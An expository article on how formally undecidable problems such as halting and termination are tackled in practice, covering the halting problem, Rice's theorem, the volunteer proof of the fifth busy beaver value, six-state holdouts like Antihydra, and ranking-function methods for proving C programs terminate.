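# How formally undecidable problems are solved in practice

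## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

In computability theory, a decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, called instances. The problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly. Determining whether a computer program will ever finish is an undecidable problem, and each program gives one instance of it. Another is determining whether a set of coloured tiles can cover the plane. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of "algorithm" in the 1930s. Under Turing's, now the usual one, an algorithm is a procedure that can be carried out by a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape to write on. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary programming language can.

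Compilers, program checkers, algebra systems and mathematicians nevertheless settle instances of undecidable problems every day. How much further a better reasoner could get depends first on what the undecidability theorems exclude, which is less than many people suppose.

Logicians also call a single statement "undecidable" when a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it, a use that *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) separates from the first. "Independent" is the better word for such a statement, and it leaves "undecidable" for families of questions.

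### The halting problem

An instance of the halting problem is a program together with an input. The answer is yes if the program eventually stops on that input, and no if it runs forever.

The standard proof that no algorithm answers every instance is short. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present it as follows. Suppose that some procedure T always returned the right answer. A program is a piece of text, so one program can serve as the input of another, or of itself. Now write a program q that takes the text of a program p and does this:

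1. It uses T to find out whether p halts on its own text.
2. If T returns yes, q goes into an endless loop.
3. If T returns no, q stops immediately.

When q runs on its own text, it loops if T returns yes and stops if T returns no. T is wrong either way, so no such T exists. Logicians call this argument diagonal because it can be pictured as a table with a row for every program, a column for every program text, and "halts" or "runs forever" in each cell. The diagonal cells record what each program does on its own text. Given any program's text, q does the opposite of what the diagonal cell records, so q matches no row, although the table has a row for every program.

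Turing (1936) applied the diagonal argument to a different question. His machines print the binary digits of a real number rather than halting. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits and circular if it prints only finitely many. Suppose a machine D could determine which kind a machine is from its description, which Turing encoded as a whole number. He built D into a larger machine H that works through the numbers 1, 2, 3, .... When D finds the R-th number that describes a circle-free machine, H computes the first R digits of that machine's output and writes down the R-th. H skips all other numbers. Every stage ends, so H prints infinitely many digits and is circle-free.

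But H has its own description number, K. At stage K, D cannot classify H as "circular", because H is circle-free. If D classifies it as "circle-free", H must compute the first R digits of its own output to find the R-th. Those digits include the R-th, so H repeats the same instruction forever and never produces the digit. That makes H circular, which is a contradiction, so D cannot exist. Turing knew of a quicker proof that flips each digit on the diagonal, but he did not use it because it might leave the reader feeling that "there must be something wrong".

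Hamkins and Nenu found that Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor its familiar proof. Stephen Kleene gave the proof in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because he proved that a nearly identical problem, whether a program will ever print a given symbol, is undecidable. Computers can check proofs about the limits of computation. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a theorem-proving program through the halting problem proof by suggesting definitions and intermediate lemmas, and the program checked the steps.

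### Reduction, semi-decidability and Rice's theorem

Undecidability passes from one problem to another by reduction, a mechanical translation that turns each instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. Any algorithm for B would then give an algorithm for A, so if A is undecidable, B is too. Some reductions are simple, such as the one from the halting problem to the printing problem, which is to decide whether a program ever prints the symbol 0 on a given input. Any program can be rewritten so that it prints 0 just before it halts and at no other time. The new program prints 0 if and only if the old one halts, so an algorithm for the printing problem would also decide whether programs halt. Other reductions are far more laborious, but Poonen traces every undecidable problem in his survey back to the halting problem.

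It is easier to confirm that a program halts than that it runs forever, because a program that halts can be run until it stops. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance. An algorithm can also list all the programs that halt. In round N, it runs each of the first N programs for N steps and prints those that have stopped, so programs that run forever don't hold up the rest. No algorithm can list all the programs that run forever. If one could, we could decide whether any given program halts by running both listing algorithms side by side until one of them printed that program.

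Some endless programs are easy all the same. A program that returns to exactly the same state as before will repeat itself forever, and a monitor can notice the repetition. Hamkins and Nenu locate the difficulty in programs that run forever without repeating, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist. (A physical computer has finite memory, so a program on it must in the end either stop or repeat a state. This gives little comfort, because a single kilobyte of memory already has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states.)

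The tiling problem shows how far plain search can go. The problem is to decide whether copies of a finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover the whole plane, without rotation, so that touching edges match. Poonen describes a procedure that goes back to the logician Hao Wang. At step n, it searches for a covering that repeats every n squares in both directions, which would prove that the tiles cover the plane. It then checks whether there is an n × n square that the tiles cannot fill, which would prove that they don't. Wang conjectured that any set that covers the plane can also do so in a repeating pattern, in which case the procedure would always finish. Robert Berger refuted this in 1966 by embedding the halting problem in tiles. It follows that some sets cover the plane only without repetition, and later work found an example with 13 tiles. Wang's procedure never gives a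 wrong answer, and it runs forever only on these non-repeating sets. Mathematicians proved by other means that the 13 tiles cover the plane.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended undecidability to every nontrivial semantic property of programs, or in his terms, proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and nontrivial if some programs have it and some lack it.

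*What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter for programmers, contrasts two properties of programs. Whether a program finishes within ten steps on a given input is decidable, since one can simulate ten steps, but this is not a semantic property. Whether a program correctly adds two numbers is semantic, and a reduction from the halting problem shows that no algorithm can decide it. Given any program p and input x, one can write a new program that accepts two numbers, runs p on x, discards the result, and then returns the sum of the two numbers. The new program adds correctly if p halts on x and never returns if p does not, so a perfect checker for addition programs would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any other semantic property that a never-answering program lacks. If such a program has the property, the construction applies to the opposite property.

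### A class and its instances

None of these theorems makes any particular question unanswerable. For example, a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes will halt exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Nobody knows whether it is, but either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" correctly answers whether the search halts. Hence, as Poonen remarks, a single question cannot be undecidable in the algorithmic sense, even if nobody knows which program is right. The same is true of any finite collection of questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on quantum systems, includes the argument: ν instances have 2<sup>ν</sup> possible lists of answers, one of which is correct, and a program that reads from that list is a correct algorithm.

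This does not help anyone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, because decidability concerns whether a uniform method exists, not whether anyone can find the answer. In *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, Shiraishi (2026) studies square grids of quantum particles with d basic states each. He asks whether, at every grid size, some state of the whole grid minimises all the local energy terms at once. For each fixed d this is decidable, because checking a certain grid size L(d) is enough, but no algorithm computes L(d) from d. Shiraishi also constructs a system that has the property even though ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, cannot prove this, assuming that ZFC is consistent. So decidability does not guarantee that standard mathematics can settle every instance, and an undecidable class can still contain any number of easy instances.

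Turing had already drawn this distinction for the sequence that has 1 for each number describing a circle-free machine and 0 for every other number. Although the sequence is not computable, he noted that, as far as anyone knew, one might still calculate any desired number of its digits, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, an essentially new method would be needed to get more. He added in a footnote that one can often show whole classes of machines to be circle-free.

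Undecidability implies that every tool for an undecidable problem fails on infinitely many instances. If a program gave the right answer on all but finitely many, adding a table of the missing answers would produce an algorithm for the whole class, which is impossible. Infinitely many failures can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but they are rare among the whole numbers. Other theorems address how common hard instances are.

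The instance in the proof is not hard in itself either, as a short version of the proof by Strachey (1965) makes easy to see. His program P contains the termination tester T. If T reports that P terminates, P loops forever, and otherwise P returns. Suppose T is a real tool that never gives a wrong answer but may report "unknown". On P it can report neither "terminates" nor "does not terminate", since P would make either report false. If it reports "unknown", P returns, and anyone who runs P will see it stop. If T has no "unknown" answer, it must run forever on P, so anyone who knows that T makes no mistakes can conclude that P runs forever too.

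A second tool can thus settle a program that the first cannot, but there will be another program that the second cannot settle. Calude and Thompson (2016), in *Incompleteness, Undecidability and Automated Proofs*, make the same point about rules of proof. If one set of rules cannot settle a statement, other correct rules always can, if only by taking the statement as an extra axiom, but the enlarged set has unprovable statements of its own. The logician Emil Post wrote in 1941, in a passage quoted in Inference, that "once the machine is made we could prove a theorem it does not prove", and he thought this raised the mathematician above the machine. That conclusion seems too quick, because another machine could also prove the theorem, and the human proof depends on knowing that the first machine is free of error.

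Confusing a whole class of problems with its individual instances discouraged people from building tools. A developer who proposed a termination checker might be told that this was the halting problem, and the discussion might end there. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, recalled in a 2011 editorial, *Solving the Unsolvable*, that unsolvability had seemed like "an insurmountable wall" when he was a graduate student. He was responding to an article by Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko, whose tool Terminator had found subtle termination errors in Microsoft software. Their method is not guaranteed to finish, so it contradicts no theorem. Vardi urged his field to give up its "unsolvability phobia". He suspected that most real programs terminate for simple reasons because programmers almost never think of deep ones, but he offered no measurements.

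### What practical tools give up

Anyone who builds a tool for an undecidable problem has to give up something, and there are several ways to do it.

- The tool may answer "unknown". One that always did so would never be wrong and never be useful, so what matters is how often "unknown" comes up on the instances people care about.
- It may run without any time limit, like Wang's search for tilings. In practice users stop it after a while, and the result is "unknown" again.
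- It may accept only a restricted class. If a programming language has only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start, and no other way to repeat a step, every program in it halts. The price is that some useful programs no longer fit into the language.
- It may err on one side. A checker can raise an alarm for every program that it fails to prove safe, and then it misses no faults but raises false alarms. A tester that reports only crashes it has observed makes the opposite trade.

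A tool is sound if its definite answers are always right. The cautious checker is sound when it reports "safe", and the tester is sound when it reports "faulty". A method is complete if it eventually finds every proof of the kind it looks for. A simple way to achieve completeness is to go through all possible texts in order of length and check whether each is a valid proof. This may be hopelessly slow, and some true statements may have no proof of the right kind.

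Calude and Thompson use "complete" for that stronger demand, and they show that no rules for proving non-halting can be both sound and complete. If some rules were both, we could decide the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible proofs that it never halts. Exactly one of these would succeed, because soundness means that a program that halts has no such proof, and completeness means that every program that never halts has one.

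A sound tool can accompany its answer with a certificate, a finite object that a simpler program can use to check the answer. A record of the whole run certifies that a program halts on one input, but a good certificate is much shorter and covers all inputs. For example, Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor starts with two positive whole numbers a and b. It replaces the pair with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and repeats this until the second number is 0. The remainder is always smaller than b and never negative, so the second number decreases with every pass and cannot decrease forever. Such a quantity is called a ranking function, and it proves that the method terminates for every starting pair.

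Certificates also exist for programs that run forever. For example, suppose a program sets n to 1 and repeatedly adds 2, stopping if n is ever 0. On an idealised machine this program never repeats a state, so checking for repeated states would never show that it runs forever. But "n is odd" is a loop invariant, because it holds at the start and adding 2 preserves it. Since 0 is even, the program never stops.

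In both examples, someone needed an idea to find the certificate, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. The method therefore stays sound even if most of the guesses made during the search are wrong, as long as the checker rejects those.

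## Deciding whether 181 million small Turing machines halt

A tool for an undecidable problem can usually answer "unknown" when it can't decide a case, but solving the busy beaver problem for machines of a given size requires correctly determining whether every one of them halts. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962. The goal is to find S(n), the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and only the symbols 0 and 1 can take before halting when it starts on a tape filled with 0s. Machines that run forever are excluded.

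At each step, such a machine is in one of its states and its head is on one cell of the tape. The machine looks up the entry for that state and the symbol in that cell in its instruction table. The entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move one cell, and the next state. The machine halts when it reaches an empty entry.

An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape, we could run it for S(n) steps, and if it were still running, it would never halt. The same method would cover other inputs, since extra states can first write any input on the tape. The halting problem is undecidable, so no algorithm computes S(n) for every n. Each value is still a definite number that someone might prove, although for some n the standard axioms of set theory are too weak to determine it. A machine with only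 25 states can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so anyone who proves the value of S(25) must also settle the conjecture.

Experts have been pessimistic about much smaller machines. Radó and Shen Lin proved that S(3) = 21, but in 1963 Radó wrote that for four states the situation seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later, Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107. He had studied long printouts of the last few machines' runs until he was satisfied that none would halt. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. A volunteer project completed a proof in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

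### From 16.7 trillion machines to 181 million

The table of a five-state machine has ten entries. Each is either empty or holds one of 20 instructions (two symbols, two directions, five next states), so there are 21<sup>10</sup>, or about 16.7 trillion, possible tables. Most differ only in entries the machine never uses.

The proof therefore uses a method from Brady's doctoral thesis, which fills in a table entry only when the machine reaches it. The method starts with an empty table, fills the first entry in every possible way, and examines each resulting machine. If a machine reaches another empty entry, the method fills that one in every possible way too. If a machine runs forever without reaching an empty entry, its remaining empty entries don't matter. For example, when the first instruction is "write 0, move right, stay in state A", the head moves right forever, so the 21<sup>9</sup>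 (about 794 billion) tables that start with this instruction don't need to be checked separately. The method also examines only one machine from each group that differ only in the names of their states or are mirror images of each other.

This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 run forever. Nobody could know these numbers in advance, because how the method continues after each machine depends on whether that machine halts.

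### The deciders

Tristan Stérin set up the website bbchallenge.org in 2022 to coordinate the work. Most of the contributors had no academic position, and some stayed anonymous. They mainly wrote deciders, programs that answer "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown" for a given machine. The final proof tries one decider after another on each machine until it gets a definite answer. Blanchard and colleagues give the number that each method settled:

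| Method | Machines settled | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection, including short runs that halt | 175,373,810 | 96.69% |
| n-gram closed position set | 6,005,142 | 3.31% |
| Repeated word list | 6,577 | 0.0036% |
| Finite automata | 23 | under 0.0001% |
| Weighted finite automata | 17 | under 0.0001% |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Individual proofs | 13 | under 0.0001% |
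| Conversion to a machine already settled | 24 | under 0.0001% |

More than 99.9% of the machines that halt do so within 130 steps, and running the 183 slowest to the end was easy for a modern computer. Almost all the ingenuity went into proving that the others run forever.

The first decider looks for loops. It records the state and the symbol read at every step, and checks whether the record ends with the same sequence twice in a row. Such a repetition doesn't prove that the machine runs forever, since a head crossing a long row of 1s also produces a repetitive record, and the row may end. So the decider compares the positions of the head at the start of the two repetitions. If they are the same, the machine will repeat the same steps in the same place forever. If each was the farthest right the head had been at that point, the tape beyond it was still all 0, and the machine will keep repeating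 its behaviour a little farther along each time. The same holds on the left. Roughly 86% of the loops found move along the tape in this way, and a record of 130 steps was enough for nearly all of them.

A machine can also run forever without looping. Here is one with three states:

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
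| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move left, stay in B |
| C | halt | write 1, move right, go to A |

Its first seven steps look like this, with the cell under the head in bold:

| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 0 **0** 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 **0** 1 0 |
| 2 | C | 0 1 **1** 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 1 1 **0** |
| 4 | B | 0 1 **1** 1 |
| 5 | B | 0 **1** 1 1 |
| 6 | B | **0** 1 1 1 |
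| 7 | C | 1 **1** 1 1 |

The head sweeps back and forth over a growing row of 1s and adds a 1 at each end. The first full round trip, from step 3 to step 10, takes 7 steps. Each later trip takes 4 steps more than the one before, so the record never settles into a loop.

The machine would halt only if it read a 0 in state C. The closed tape language method, an idea of Marxen and Buntrock, can prove that this never happens. A configuration is the state, the position of the head and the contents of the tape taken together. The method looks for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and is closed, which means that one step from any member leads to another member. A machine that starts inside such a set can never leave it, and so it never halts. For the three-state machine, the following set works. In every member the 1s form a single unbroken row, and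 one of these holds:

- The state is A, and the head is on the row or on the first 0 to its right. The row may be empty.
- The state is B, the row is not empty, and the head is on the row or on the first 0 to its left.
- The state is C, and the head is on a 1.

The set includes the blank starting tape, with the machine in state A and an empty row. In state A, if the machine reads a 1, it moves right, onto the row or just past it. If it reads a 0, it adds a 1 to the row, moves left and enters state B. The head is then on the row or, if the row was empty before, on the 0 to the left of the new 1. In state B, if the machine reads a 1, it moves left, onto the row or just past it. If it reads a 0, it adds a 1 at the left end, moves right onto the row's previous first 1 and enters state C. From there it moves right and enters state A. Every step stays inside the set, and in no member of the set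 does the machine read a 0 in state C.

The set contains configurations that never occur. For example, it includes state A with three 1s on the tape, although the machine always has an even number of 1s in state A. A larger set that is easy to describe works just as well, as long as it is closed and contains no halting configuration. The set is like the loop invariant "n is odd" for a program that adds 2 to n forever. The method is a form of abstract interpretation, which runs a program on simplified descriptions of sets of states.

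The other deciders search for suitable sets automatically. The n-gram decider keeps only the state, the symbol under the head and the n symbols on each side. When the head moves, the decider needs a symbol it has not kept, so it tries every symbol that fits the n-symbol strings it has already recorded on that side. There are finitely many combinations of state and nearby symbols. If the decider runs out of new ones without finding a halting instruction, the machine never halts.

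For the three-state machine, n = 1 is enough. The machine enters or stays in state B only by writing a 1 and moving left, so in state B there is always a 1 just to the right of the head. When it then moves right into state C, it reads that 1. The same value of n was enough for 3,291,498 of the five-state machines. With larger n, and with versions that also record the machine's earlier visits to each cell, the n-gram decider decided 99.89% of the non-halting machines that loop detection had left undecided.

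The repeated word decider treats a block of symbols that occurs a few times in a row as one that may repeat any number of times. The automata methods describe sets of configurations with finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols with a fixed amount of memory. The weighted version also keeps a running total, so it can compare quantities on the two sides of the head. Finding an automaton could take weeks of brute-force search, but checking one is quick, so the final proof omits the search and includes 40 finished automata as certificates.

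### Thirteen individual proofs and one check by computer

The deciders failed on thirteen machines, all of which were already known. In 2003 the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, published a program that he said left 43 five-state machines unsolved. His claim was hard to verify because the program was 6,000 lines of undocumented code. Eight of the thirteen were on his list, and he had marked the other five as easy to prove by hand.

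Those five keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed linear relation and would halt if the relation ever failed. Five others each run two binary counters and would halt if a counter overflowed at the wrong moment. The remaining three are one of a kind:

- Skelet #1 does end in a travelling loop, but only after about 5.4 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, and each repetition takes 8,468,569,863 steps. No step-by-step simulation could get that far. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the loop with a simulator that skips over long predictable stretches.
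- Skelet #10 counts on both sides of the tape at once, writing each number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers. It would halt if the two counters ever disagreed.
- Skelet #17 transforms a growing list of numbers and would halt if the first two were 0 and all the others even. It was the last to fall, and its formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

A proof with 181 million cases can easily contain mistakes. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a version written in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The Coq version proves that the deciders are sound and then runs them on the whole enumeration inside Coq, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. The only axiom the proof adds to Coq's logic is that two functions are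 equal if they agree on every input.

A second proof assistant, Lean, has since accepted the result. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, the volunteers' monthly bulletin on BusyBeaverWiki, Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the proof into Lean, and by 25 July the translation covered every machine.

Brady's 1990 prediction failed after 34 years. A few general ideas were enough to settle all but a tiny fraction of the five-state machines without a deep theory of them, and people could then work for months on the handful remaining. This worked because no five-state machine turned out to depend on a famous unsolved problem, which Blanchard and colleagues consider surprising and lucky.

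### Six states and Antihydra

This luck does not extend to six states. The same enumeration produces about 33 billion six-state machines, and even some that halt run too long to simulate. The longest known run is that of a machine mxdys found in June 2025. Its number of steps exceeds a tower of powers 2<sup>2<sup>2</sup></sup>... whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, so only a mathematical analysis of the machine can show that it halts.

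The greater obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, which mxdys singled out in June 2024. Its behaviour comes down to simple arithmetic. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter, and if it is odd, subtract 1. Then multiply the number by 3/2, rounding down, and repeat:

| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 | 454 | 681 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
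| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 |

Antihydra halts if and only if the counter reaches −1, which happens when more than two thirds of the numbers so far have been odd. On the tape, the counter is a row of 1s. The machine removes a 1 for each odd number and halts if there is none to remove.

If each number were odd or even at random with equal probability, the counter would rise by 1/2 per round on average. Let x be the chance that it ever falls one unit below its present value. With probability 1/2 it falls at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall by three units, which has probability x<sup>3</sup>. So x = 1/2 + x<sup>3</sup>/2, and because the counter tends to rise, the relevant solution is x = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The chance of ever falling n units is x<sup>n</sup>. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, contributors have simulated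 2<sup>38</sup> rounds, after which the counter stood above 2<sup>37</sup>. The chance of a fall from there to −1 would be less than 1 in 10<sup>28,000,000,000</sup>.

Nobody seriously expects Antihydra to halt, but this is not a proof, because the numbers are not random and each is determined by the one before. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that poor probabilistic models can predict that a machine will certainly halt even when there is a proof that it never does. A proof that Antihydra never halts would have to rule out an extremely long run of mostly odd numbers far out in the sequence.

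Mathematicians can prove little about such sequences. The best-known related question is the Collatz problem, which asks whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 leads every starting number to 1. A more closely related question is whether the fractional parts of a constant multiplied by increasing powers of 3/2 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A proof that they are would answer another old question, Mahler's Z-number problem, and might also show that the odd and even numbers in Antihydra's sequence are balanced. The science journalist Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, judged the machine to be beyond any known mathematical technique.

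Contributors call such machines Cryptids. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* defines them as machines that follow a fairly simple mathematical rule leading to a problem presumed to be hard, though this definition is somewhat subjective. About twenty of the known six-state machines are Cryptids, and some of them probably halt. One has an estimated 2 in 5 chance of halting. Another is Space Needle, which Kate worked on intermittently for more than a month before admitting defeat in *All About Space Needle*. In September 2026 a contributor searched 100 million terms of the sequence behind Space Needle for a power of 2 and found none.

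Another six-state machine, which may also be a Cryptid, can be described with simple arithmetic. The pair (a, b) starts as (1, 2). If a is at least as large as b, the pair becomes (a − b, 4b + 2). Otherwise, it becomes (2a + 1, b − a). The next pairs are (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18) and (3, 17). The machine halts if the two numbers are ever equal, and nobody knows whether they will be.

Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly in jest, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Proving it would require settling whether Antihydra, a six-state machine that encodes a hard problem, halts. Brady had less reason for his prediction about S(5), because he could not point to a five-state machine of that kind.

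### The shrinking list of holdouts

Machines whose halting status is still unsettled are called holdouts. BusyBeaverWiki keeps the dated lists for six states, including these:

| Date | Six-state holdouts |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 1,458,704 |
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 |
| 8 November 2024 | 4,408 |
| 30 August 2025 | 2,592 |
| 21 September 2025 | 1,691 |
| 30 December 2025 | 1,326 |
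| 28 February 2026 | 1,214 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

Contributors supply the lists, and the wiki does not require independent verification. The falls in the number of holdouts also overstate how many machines have been solved, because contributors have merged machines when the answer for one implies the answer for another. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the 608 holdouts of 30 October represent 1,303 separate machines.

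The early drops in the number of undecided machines came from running deciders in bulk. The May 2024 count, for instance, came from running a faster version of the five-state deciders on the previous list. Later progress took far more work per machine. Reducing the list to 1,214 machines took about 2,000 individual proofs, compared with 13 for the whole five-state problem.

Progress sped up again in the autumn of 2026. The list lost 391 entries in September and October, compared with 327 in the previous eight months. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for September 2026 describes AI solvers as a large factor in that month's progress, but it does not count the machines they settled. Other factors also contributed. The machines solved in September include a group of 16 and another of 31 with similar behaviour, and one good idea can settle many similar machines. Steady progress was also possible without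 AI. *TMBR* for February 2026 credits new simulation methods and an improved automaton decider with removing 100 entries.

The contribution of AI is easier to measure on related problems. In September 2026, a contributor called prurq used OpenAI's GPT-6 and the AI prover Aristotle on machines with two states and five symbols, of which 60 were still open. This produced 22 proofs in Lean, which mxdys confirmed in Rocq on 3 November. Those proofs, and the discovery that another machine halts, reduced the number of open machines to 37. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced proofs for all 140 remaining programs of one size in Fractran, a language whose programs are lists of fractions, though BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for that month still treated the result as tentative. The August *TMBR* records that a contributor used Claude that month to prove a value of a variant of the busy beaver function.

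By contrast, the Coq version of the five-state proof involved no AI code completion. In a separate test, AI systems attempted the first 100 lemmas of the Coq proof for four states and proved 58% of them. By late 2026, AI systems were supplying new proofs of non-halting that a proof assistant could check, but whether Antihydra halts was still unknown.

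## Proving that C programs terminate

Each busy beaver machine starts on a blank tape, so there is only one run to consider. An ordinary program accepts many inputs, and the people who rely on it want it to finish on all of them. Deciding whether it does is harder in theory, because neither termination on every input nor failure to terminate on at least one is even semi-decidable. Running the program can confirm that it halts on one input, but infinitely many others remain. A tool that proves termination therefore needs a finite argument that covers all inputs at once.

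Termination proofs are useful for device drivers, the code through which an operating system controls hardware, because a driver routine that never returns may freeze the computer. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) describes a fault of this kind in a Windows driver for serial ports. A loop in the driver reads characters until it has as many as the caller requested. On each pass, it calls another driver and adds the number of characters received to a counter. If the other driver reports success but delivers 0 characters, the counter stays the same, and the loop may run forever.

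### Ranking functions and well-founded orders

The ranking function for Euclid's method takes natural numbers as its values. In 1949 Turing proposed a more general form that allows other orders. An order is well-founded if no sequence in it goes down forever. The natural numbers are well-founded, but the integers are not, because 0, -1, -2, ... goes down forever. The positive fractions are not well-founded either, because 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... also goes down forever. A ranking function gives every state of the program a value in a well-founded order, and every pass through the loop must lower that value. An endless run would produce values that go down forever, which is impossible in a well-founded order, so the loop must terminate.

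The values need not be single numbers. Consider this loop, in which the user chooses a branch on every pass and the variables are whole numbers of any size:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    either   x := x - 1;  y := any whole number
    or       y := y - 1
```

No linear function ax + by + c is a ranking function for it. The branch that lowers x can set y to anything. If b were positive, a large new y would raise the function, and if b were negative, a very negative new y would raise it. So b must be 0, but then the branch that lowers y leaves the function unchanged.

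More complicated ranking functions don't help as long as their values are natural numbers. Suppose such a function gave the state x = 2, y = 1 the rank N. The branch that lowers x can lead from there to x = 1, y = N + 1, and the loop can then lower y another N + 1 times. The rank must fall at every step, but after the first step it is below N, so it cannot fall N + 1 more times.

The ordered pair (x, y) does work. We order pairs the way a dictionary orders words, comparing the y values only if the x values are equal. Every pass through the loop lowers the pair, because either x falls, and the new y doesn't matter, or x stays the same and y falls. Pairs of natural numbers are well-founded in this order, because x can fall only finitely often, and y can fall only finitely often between two falls of x. The user can move from (2, 1) to (1, 1000) and keep the loop going for another thousand passes,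 but the loop must eventually end.

Computer scientists call such a pair a lexicographic ranking function. Longer tuples and larger well-founded orders handle more programs, but some programs need an order so large that the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove it well-founded.

### Finding a linear ranking function

Checking a ranking function is usually easy, and finding one is the hard part. Many tools therefore look only for linear functions, and only for loops whose conditions and updates are linear. *Eventual Linear Ranking Functions* (2013) includes a small example. In slightly simplified form, it is a loop that runs while x ≥ 0 and y ≤ −1, and each pass adds y to x and then subtracts 1 from y. If x′ and y′ are the values after the pass, every pass satisfies four inequalities:

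- x ≥ 0
- −y − 1 ≥ 0
- x + y − x′ ≥ 0
- y − 1 − y′ ≥ 0

The tool has to choose a, b and c so that f = ax + by + c is never negative at the start of a pass through the loop and falls by at least 1 during the pass. Both conditions must hold for infinitely many states, so the tool cannot check them one state at a time.

Farkas' lemma applies to any system of linear inequalities that has at least one solution. Another linear inequality follows from such a system exactly when we can obtain it by multiplying the given inequalities by non-negative numbers, adding them up, and perhaps weakening the constant. We can therefore prove that an inequality holds in every state by finding a finite number of suitable multipliers.

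In the example, the requirement that f falls by at least 1 is

ax + by − ax′ − by′ − 1 ≥ 0.

The variable x′ appears only in x + y − x′ ≥ 0, and y′ only in y − 1 − y′ ≥ 0, so the multipliers of these inequalities must be a and b respectively. Multipliers cannot be negative, so a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. The coefficients of y agree only if the multiplier of −y − 1 ≥ 0 is also a. Comparing the constants then gives a + b ≥ 1.

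The requirement that f is never negative contains neither x′ nor y′, so only x ≥ 0 and −y − 1 ≥ 0 can contribute to it. The coefficient of y in −y − 1 is negative, so b is at most 0. Together the two requirements leave b = 0 and a ≥ 1, and the simplest solution is f = x. Adding x + y − x′ ≥ 0 and −y − 1 ≥ 0 gives x − x′ − 1 ≥ 0, which confirms that x falls by at least 1 with every pass.

A computer does the same calculation for loops with many variables. The unknown coefficients and multipliers appear only in linear equations and inequalities, and *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (2010) explains how standard linear programming methods, such as the simplex algorithm, solve them.

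The tool replaces an undecidable question, whether the loop terminates, with a decidable one, whether it has a linear ranking function. Ben-Amram and Genaim (2012) determined how hard the decidable question is in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*. If the variables are rational numbers, an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time. If they are integers, the question is coNP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. Both results also hold for lexicographic tuples of linear functions.

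Some loops terminate without having a linear ranking function. *AProVE (KoAT + LoAT)* (Lommen and Giesl, 2025) discusses one that runs while 0 < x < y and on each pass multiplies x by 3 and y by 2. Since x grows faster, it must catch up with y. From x = 1 and y = 10 this takes six passes, after which x = 729 and y = 640. But both variables grow on every pass, and Farkas' lemma shows that no linear combination of them falls with every pass while staying above a fixed bound.

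### Several partial arguments instead of one

A real program may contain many loops and branches, so a single ranking function for the whole program can be very complicated. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko built Terminator to use a set of simple ranking functions instead, which need not be in any order.

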